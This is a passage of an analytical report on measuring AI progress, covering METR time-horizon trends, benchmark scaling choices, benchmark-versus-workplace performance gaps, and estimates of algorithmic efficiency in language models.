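On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had sped up. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. Several of the upward-curving shapes predicted nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

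WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its data best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the conditions developers have been training them for. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in slope.

None of the eight shapes levels off. The researchers didn't test a logistic curve, and they constrained the curved shapes to bend only upward. This makes the study a weaker answer to Ge and colleagues, but it is still relevant. Two of the shapes could have shown a slowdown, because the line that may change slope and the separate line for reasoning models could each have become shallower. If growth had dropped sharply after mid-2025, one of these should have shown it. On three measures, the reasoning line was steeper instead.

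The slope had risen by April 2026, which rules out a bend in mid-2025 but not a later one. If reasoning follows its own S-curve, the early phase would look like the pattern Epoch AI found, with a jump followed by a steeper line.

### How solid is the acceleration?

METR's own revision also showed faster recent growth. On the new suite, horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old one. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of running them on the new tasks.

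The measured doubling time since 2023 fell by between a fifth and a quarter when METR changed the tasks. The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but also that they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. These data can't support a doubling time quoted to the day.

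Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in each task's human time. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change.

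METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, which would understate the horizons of the newest models in particular, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias.

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long it takes people. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this holds over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.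 A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases.

Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so some of the rapid growth METR measured in 2024 may reflect the measurement scale rather than better models. The stretch can't explain the later growth, which all took place above it. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither they nor METR uses release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in any particular trend over time.

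### When the tasks run out

By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Its dataset had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find where a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the model usually fails. Few were left, so the interval for Opus 4.6 stretched from 5.3 to 66 hours. The times for the longest tasks were also mostly guesses, because people had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

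When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measurements in that range can show a false plateau, as ordinary benchmarks do when scores approach 100%. They can also exaggerate growth, because one or two lucky successes on long tasks shift the estimate a lot.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models do worse. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time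 of about 3.6 months.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the horizon had risen to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, as in the original trend, it would have reached about seven hours. An inflection point in June 2025 would imply a ceiling of roughly an eighth of the horizon METR measured.

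The best case for a recent bend in METR's published figures is weak. It compares Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 with the 27 hours measured in November, which is little more than one doubling in nine months and slower even than the original trend. But the 12-hour figure comes from a nearly exhausted test and has an interval that includes 27 hours, while the 27-hour figure comes from harder tasks. If the harder tasks halved every model's horizon relative to the old ones, correcting for that would cut the apparent doubling time over the nine months from 7.7 months to 4.1. The same correction would change the doubling time since March 2025 much less, from 4.2 months to 3.5.

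The difference between the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also doesn't show that the trend slowed during 2026. Changing the tasks in January had already moved the estimate for models since 2024 by 20 days, and the original suite gave almost exactly 110 days.

Forecasters at METR have had trouble with the same ambiguity. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in March that this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November are much closer to her first forecast. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because the year wasn't over and she was thinking of tasks like those in the old suite. But it does show how easily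 one noisy measurement near the limit of what a test can measure can make the pace of progress seem to have changed.

The November results don't rule out a ceiling, even a fairly close one. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling has slowed far too little for METR's data to show it, so a ceiling of 270 hours, or about seven working weeks, would fit everything METR has measured. Whether such a ceiling exists matters a great deal to someone whose job consists of year-long projects.

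Beyond that length, the measure may stop working. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be divided, and a project that takes years nearly always can. If very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might take on projects of almost any size by dividing them up and keeping good records. The time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. She doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

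## Does the answer depend on what is measured?

METR's time horizon has risen roughly exponentially, but other charts of the same models show a straight line or an S-curve. Much of the difference comes from what the vertical axis measures, which can be the percentage of test questions a model gets right, a statistical estimate of its ability, or the length of the tasks it completes.

### One family of models on three scales

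In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, offered four benchmark charts as evidence that AI was improving exponentially. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that his fitted curves led to impossible scores. On GDPval, which compares AI models with human experts, the curve was at 87% in early March and would have passed 100% in late April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores had risen from about 12% to 94%, and the eight newest models all fell below the curve. The essay concludes that the charts are evidence of slowing, logistic improvement.

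Mollick's curves did have the wrong shape for an exponential, but their flattening is weak evidence of a slowdown, because percentage scores must flatten near 100% regardless. The odds of a right answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) have no upper limit. They roughly double when a score rises from 50% to 67%, or from 94% to 97%. As the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 12% to 94%, the odds rose more than a hundredfold.

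The ECI's formula comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. It uses the logarithm of these odds. If capability rises linearly, the log-odds on any one benchmark also rise linearly, and the percentage score follows an S-curve. METR's formula has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of the time horizon for capability and the logarithm of the task's length for difficulty. The time horizon is therefore an exponential function of the capability that an item response model would estimate.

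METR's original estimates for six OpenAI models illustrate all three scales. The percentage column shows scores on an imaginary test made up entirely of tasks that take a person ten minutes. Turning a horizon into a score on this test requires knowing how fast success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. A task therefore had to be about 5.5 times shorter for the odds of success to rise from even to 4 to 1. The table assumes the same ratio for every model. The ability score sets GPT-4 at 100, and each additional ten points doubles the odds of success.

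| Model | Release | Score on ten-minute tasks | Ability score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1% | 40 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3% | 58 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 9% | 74 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 38% | 100 | 5.4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 86% | 134 | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 91% | 141 | 173 minutes |

The percentage rose by 8 points in the first 37 months, by 77 in the next 37, and by 5 in the last seven, so its curve is S-shaped. The ability score rose by 34, 60 and 7 points over the same periods, or between about 1 and 1.6 points a month throughout. The horizon grew by about half a minute, then by an hour and a half, then by an hour and 19 minutes in the last seven months. Someone could therefore use the same six measurements to argue that progress had nearly stopped, by citing the percentages,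 or that it had never been faster, by citing the horizon.

Scores near the bottom of a percentage scale are as misleading as scores near the top. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that extending a straight line through scores on tasks AI can barely do might suggest that success is decades or even centuries away. He considers this unreasonable because benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to rise in a straight line. In the table, scores rose from 1% to 3% over the 15 months between the first two models. At that pace, OpenAI's models would have reached 50% in the 2040s, but they passed it by April 2025.

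### Why small gains in reliability make tasks much longer

A long task consists of many steps, and a model that rarely fails at any one of them can still fail at the whole. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, every step has to succeed, and a failure at one step doesn't change the chances at the next. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time:

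n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% reliability per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly be visible on a chart of single-step scores, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. When errors are rare, the feasible number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length doubles at the same intervals.

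Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. In their experiments, models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers gave the models the plan and the facts they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

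The same experiments also show that the simple formula overestimates the length of task a model can complete when its errors lead to more errors. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it and also allowed them to carry out many more steps in one turn.

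An agent that checks its work can do better than the formula predicts. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and fix the code, so one mistake needn't ruin the task. It's much harder to recover from a badly chosen research question, because the evidence that the choice was bad may take weeks to appear.

Tasks also differ in what they require. If a model made errors at the same constant rate on every task, its 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon, because ln 0.5 is 3.1 times ln 0.8. For GPT-5 it was 5.5 times shorter. METR's finding that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon suggests that the gap is larger because some tasks require a skill the model lacks. Making fewer careless errors or trying again won't help with those tasks.

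Compounding reliability explains how steady improvement could produce exponential growth in task length, but it doesn't guarantee that this growth will continue. If the error rate per step couldn't fall below 0.1%, for instance, the horizon would level off at 693 steps.

### Does "exponential" describe the models or the ruler?

An engineer can report a sound's power in watts or its level in decibels. If the power grows exponentially, the decibel level rises in a straight line. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to a physical quantity that instruments can measure. Nobody has found such a quantity for general capability. Test designers observe right and wrong answers, then choose a formula that turns them into a scale. Another formula could keep every model in the same order while stretching one part of the scale and compressing another.

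The objection applies to time horizons too, even though minutes are real units. A somewhat harder task can take a person ten times as long, and a less skilled person may need several times as long as an expert on the same task. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, and the difficulty models can handle rises by equal steps each year, their time horizon will grow exponentially. The exponential would then come from how human time increases with difficulty, and the models' improvement could equally well be described as linear.

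Taking the horizon as a direct measure of capability also implies strangely fast progress. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than double that of Opus 4.5, which, as Cotra notes, had come out only two and a half months earlier. If capability were proportional to the horizon, AI would have advanced further in those months than in its entire previous history. Measurement error explains some of the jump, but any exponential that doubles within a few months eventually has the same implication.

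Test designers also change their tests as models improve, because a benchmark is useful only if it separates the models people want to compare. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. METR's suite likewise combines very short software actions with much longer projects. The ECI and the time horizon both appear to speed up around 2024. A change in the kind of test could have contributed to both, so they aren't fully independent evidence of acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks include longer tasks.

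Some conclusions don't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If new models stopped outperforming old ones, this would be visible on any scale. A forecast that AI will complete a particular project by a particular date also doesn't depend on the units of the chart it is based on. But a claim that capability in general is growing exponentially, or has passed an inflection point, has no definite meaning until someone specifies which quantity is growing.

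Task length is a reasonable quantity to measure, because employers buy labour by the hour, and an agent they can leave alone for a week is useful in ways that one they must check every hour is not. Anyone planning around such agents has good reason to track hours rather than the logarithm of hours. The exponential growth in hours therefore describes something people care about, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily worth twice as much. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and most jobs include work that METR's tasks leave out.

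Money also has a natural unit. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, so the company evidently considers the work valuable. Money measures usefulness more directly than a test score, but it also reflects prices and competition. If several developers offer equally good models, customers may pay less for a model that does more.

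### Benchmark horizons and work inside the laboratories

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the task lengths AI models reach on benchmarks don't carry over to the workplace, which matters if task length is meant to indicate how well AI can do real work. He estimated time horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models by converting their ECI scores to METR's scale, then compared these with horizons drawn from the companies' data on internal use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The horizons forecast in AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, were 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

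In another comparison, Naam reconstructed the horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 as 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He attributes the gap to a selection effect, because tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks and real work is messier.

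The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how coding agents are speeding up its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, then estimated how many the agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
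|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these figures into rough horizons if the bands represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of at least a year and a half. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures are far below the shortest band in the table. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's estimate of 12, and the slow growth at 80% agrees with his finding.

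So even the company's own data can support opposite conclusions about the speed of progress. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks, and the horizon at 50% success grew at close to the pace of METR's benchmark. But the success rate also came to depend less on task length. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March and cut them by a little over a third in October. Something else must therefore account for more of the failures. One possibility is the type of work, since EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs trained models for users.

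One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the ECI may be a poor basis for it. Because the horizon grows exponentially with the ECI, an error of a few points can multiply the horizon. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of 27 hours for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, it is roughly five to seven hours. Naam's 26.7 hours therefore looks several times too long, and the ratio of 133 falls to somewhere between 20 and 35. That is close to the 33 he found when he matched models, so the objection weakens the 133 more than his main result.

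Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the best models' benchmark horizon is so much longer than what those two companies see internally, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable detail.

The remaining objection, that some tasks are impossible, could greatly affect the 80% horizon. Suppose that no agent working alone can complete 15% of OpenAI's assignments, perhaps because they need a permission or decision that only a person can give. To complete 80% of all assignments, an agent would then have to complete 94% of the others. For a model whose success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, this makes the horizon about 5.5 times shorter, which would reduce a ratio of 33 to 6. If more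 than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. These failures should count in an estimate of how much work a company can hand over, but they aren't a good measure of the model's skill.

The two sets of task times may also not be comparable. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks on METR's code about ten times as fast as outside professionals, because they already knew the code. METR's benchmark times come mostly from people who were new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task rated at two hours could take an outsider much longer, and the internal horizon would look too short compared with METR's. ErnestScribbler found that ordinary differences between people account for a factor of 2.3, which is too small to explain Naam's ratios, but familiarity with the work might explain a large part of them.

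OpenAI's results also depend on whether agents must work without human help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If that was also true in October, agents with occasional help completed over 70% of such tasks, twice the unaided rate. This comparison is rough because Fortune measures task length by the agents' time, while EconoTimes uses estimated human effort. But a researcher who answers one question during a day-long task still saves most of a day.

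Google's own conclusions are consistent with Naam's estimate. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remain involved and research as a whole has not sped up significantly.

Naam has good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long an assignment an employer can confidently delegate. His evidence that the underlying trend is much slower is weaker. If the ratio stayed at 33, an exponential trend would remain exponential, and each milestone would come five doublings later, or about a year and a half at METR's recent pace. The trend would be slower only if the ratio kept growing, and in OpenAI's figures, whether it grows depends heavily on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%.

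### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The clearest signs of a gap come from tasks without a checkable answer. METR's November update included several that call for judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

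A likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a computer can supply one quickly when the task is to prove a theorem or write a program that passes its tests. Judging a choice of research direction may take months, and experts may disagree about it. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

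In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in people and organisations will matter more for AI's effects. Kapoor told reporters that METR's results on open-ended work didn't surprise him, and that researchers need to do much more of this kind of evaluation.

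The gap could widen even if models improve steadily at open-ended work, as long as they improve faster at checkable work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Their results suggest that progress on open-ended work started from a lower level and that its pace is harder to establish, not that it has stopped.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for employees. A pass mark like this shows an employer whether a model's work is good enough, but it is a coarse measure of progress. A model that needs an hour of correction and one that needs five minutes both fail, although the second is far more useful.

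The same problem affects METR's evaluation-design task. When every attempt fails, the result doesn't show whether the model is nearly good enough or nowhere close. Erdil argues that extrapolating from current performance works best for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. For those, he would estimate the difficulty from the data and computing power needed to learn the task, using the human brain as a benchmark. That method is much more speculative, but forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero.

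## How is the falling cost of a fixed perplexity measured?

Researchers fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach that level as methods improve. The result is easier to interpret than a rising test score, because halving the compute means the same thing at any level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) took this approach to image recognition, and the later work on language models builds on that paper.

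### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, as their target. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. The researchers trained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded when each one first matched that score. They calculated the compute used up to that point by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

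GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute, so it used about 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half the compute per pass, so it used 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law in its original form (a doubling every two years) would have made chips 11 times as efficient.

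The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods, grew 7.5 million-fold over the same period.

This fairly direct measurement still depends on details that seem minor. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured saving in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the later networks during training often raised their measured efficiency two to four times but hardly changed their final accuracy. The pace also varied by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving between a 2014 system and a 2017 one.

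Retraining a decade of language models at full size would cost far too much. Hernandez and Brown suggested instead using a scaling law to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. Ho and colleagues used a similar approach to estimate the eight-month halving time.

### A scaling law with time in it

Ho and colleagues collected perplexity scores for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The scores came from three benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test text, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. The analysis required each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which were all available for about 231 models.

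They then added time to the ordinary scaling law:

L = E + A / (N·e^(g₁t))^a + B / (D·e^(g₂t))^b

E is still the floor. A and B set the sizes of the two removable parts of the loss, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those parts shrink as the model size N or the number of training tokens D grows. The new symbols are t, the number of years since a reference date, and the growth rates g₁ and g₂. Better methods make a model of size N perform like a larger one of size N·e^(g₁t), and make D tokens as useful as D·e^(g₂t) tokens. If g₂ is 0.69, for example, one token a year after the reference date is as useful as about two tokens were at that date.

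Compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g₁ + g₂ when N and D stay the same. The time in which the compute needed for a fixed loss halves is therefore

halving time = ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂)

The researchers calculate g₁ and g₂ indirectly, by estimating how fast each part of the loss shrinks per year at a fixed size and dividing that rate by the part's exponent. In their preferred fit, the data part shrinks by about 3.8% a year and its exponent, b, is 0.030, so g₂ is 0.038/0.030, or about 1.27. The corresponding rate for model size is close to zero. Together, the two rates give a halving time of about six and a half months.

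Because b is so small, a slight change in it changes the halving time a lot. If b were 0.040 and the yearly shrinkage stayed the same, the halving time would be about nine months. The 90% interval for b runs from 0.020 to 0.050.

The fit determines the total progress much better than it determines how much came from data and how much from model size. When the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their models, a higher rate for data usually came with a lower rate for model size, so the fit doesn't show that all the progress came from using data better.

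### Choosing among 90 versions

The equation can take many forms. For instance, the benchmarks might share exponents or have their own, and progress might apply to model size, data or both. Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large parameter values, for a total of 90 versions. They compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted each version to every model except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for each model.

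Versions without progress over time had a mean squared error of about 0.063. The version the researchers preferred had separate values of A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. Its error was about 0.047, and its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Another version had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but it had more parameters and a separate rate of progress for each benchmark.

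A model's date helps predict its perplexity even when its size and data are known, which is good evidence that methods improved. But cross-validation can't show that they improved exponentially, because none of the 15 structures allows progress to level off.

The researchers tested whether the pace of progress changed by allowing different rates before and after the start of a chosen year, and repeated this for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. This counts slightly against the idea that methods were already reaching a limit by 2023, when the data end. But the test was too weak to detect a modest slowdown, and the data include few models from before 2017.

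### How certain is eight months?

The March 2024 preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The preprint's interval comes from the preferred version of the equation alone, while the published one pools the results of different structures and so also reflects uncertainty about which structure is right. The wider interval therefore doesn't by itself mean that the estimate became less certain.

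| Estimate | Median | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred version | 8.4 months | not given | 4.5–14.3 |
| Preprint, ten best versions pooled | 7.8 months | not given | 1.5–17.6 |
| Published, preferred version | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| Published, all structures pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 | 0.9–24.6 |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues also rechecked their data and corrected some errors. In a like-for-like comparison, the preferred version's interval widened mainly at the fast end.

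If the compute needed to reach a fixed perplexity halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year. With a halving time of 22 months it falls by a factor of 1.5, and with a halving time of two months by a factor of 64. Over three years, the slow end of this range gives a threefold reduction and the fast end a reduction of more than 260,000-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. The slow end is more believable, and it would still mean substantial progress.

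Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler method, closer to what Hernandez and Brown did for images. They picked a reference model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and compared the training compute. The halving time was 11.7 months for models matching Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, and 16.6 months for models matching ALiBi, a more recent one. They don't rely on these figures, because they depend on the choice of reference model and on a handful of later models. But this method needs neither a scaling law nor an estimate of b, and both halving times are longer than the headline figure.

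### Are the perplexity scores comparable?

Researchers calculate perplexity in different ways. Dividing text into parts of words instead of whole words can lower a model's perplexity by about 30% without any change in its design. Undoing the odd formatting of WikiText-103 lowers it by about 10%. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of improvements in methods also lowers perplexity by about 10%, so a change in tokenisation can look like more than three years of progress.

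In a bad case, where every recent model benefited from such a 30% reduction and no early model did, the reduction would account for nearly a third of the apparent improvement over 11 years. Correcting for it would lengthen an eight-month halving time to almost 12 months. The real bias is probably smaller, because most models tested on the same benchmark used vocabularies of similar size. When the researchers added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time was 5.5 months, slightly shorter than in their preferred fit.

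Newer models can use a longer context, meaning more of the preceding text, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context might be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. This gain is harder to classify. Longer context can be seen as an advance in methods, which would be a reason to include it, but it also means that old and new models may not have been given the same test.

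A model can also score well because it was trained on the test text. About 13% of the models had trained on both the benchmark's training text and its test text, while around 85% had trained on the training text but not the test text. Refitting the equation to that second group gave a halving time of 5.7 months (90% interval 1.7 to 12.6), so leaked test text doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Training on text similar to the test is a subtler problem. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed total amount of training data reduced a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That is a bigger drop than three years of typical progress. Some of it may come from better data in general, but some probably comes from data that resembles the test. The equation can't separate the two effects, so both count as algorithmic progress.

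The researchers also had to decide how to count text that a model trains on repeatedly. Some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes through a small dataset. The preferred fit counts the text once, which greatly understates the compute used to train these models. Counting every pass in full gave a median halving time of 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22.0 months. When the researchers also included models with an unknown number of passes, assuming one pass for each, the interval included no progress at all. They argue against counting every pass in full because a model learns less from each repetition.

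### Better methods or more compute?

If the compute required to reach a fixed perplexity halved every seven and a half months between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect by the end as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a little under two-thirds of this increase came from using more physical compute.

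The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues report no gain even half that large in their data, though they wouldn't expect one, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to match a recent one. Some recent methods may also help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained old and new designs and concluded that the saving in compute depends heavily on scale. So the figure doesn't mean that today's methods could match any 2023 model with 22,000 times less compute than it used.

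Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and calculated how much a larger model, more data and better methods each contributed to the improvement in perplexity. The effect of each change depends on which others have already happened, so they averaged it over every possible order, a technique known as Shapley values. Larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5% to 40%.

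The share of the improvement that comes from better methods depends on the years compared. It is 24% between a 2012 language model and GPT-3, but only 7% between a 2018 model and GPT-3. Developers began spending much more on compute in those years, and faster growth in compute can lower the share from methods even if methods keep improving at the same pace. Ho and colleagues consider this a likelier explanation than researchers running out of ideas, because the test for a change of pace showed no slowdown after 2018.

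The most important single advance was the transformer, the design that almost all large language models have used since soon after its introduction in 2017. To estimate its value, the researchers added a factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. Their best estimate of this reduction was 5.4%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would need about 9.6 times as much compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) to achieve the same reduction. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 23% of the total gain from better methods, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

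Ho and colleagues tried to measure how fast methods had improved without the transformer by excluding all transformer models from their analysis. That removed almost half their data, and the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time would mean methods were getting worse, so the remaining data can't show whether progress was steady or came largely in one jump.

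### Developers choose how much data to use

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some are ahead of others, and how good their methods are may affect how much compute and data they choose to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimated halving time in either direction.

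Suppose the developers with the best methods also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but only the amount of data is visible, so the fit attributes too much of their success to data and overestimates b. Because the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by b, the fit then underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with better methods use less data because they can beat their competitors without it.

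Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study and setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. When the correlation between the quality of developers' methods and the size of their datasets was 0.5, the fit estimated progress at 16.5% a year. When the correlation was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much developers' methods differ, which he had to assume.

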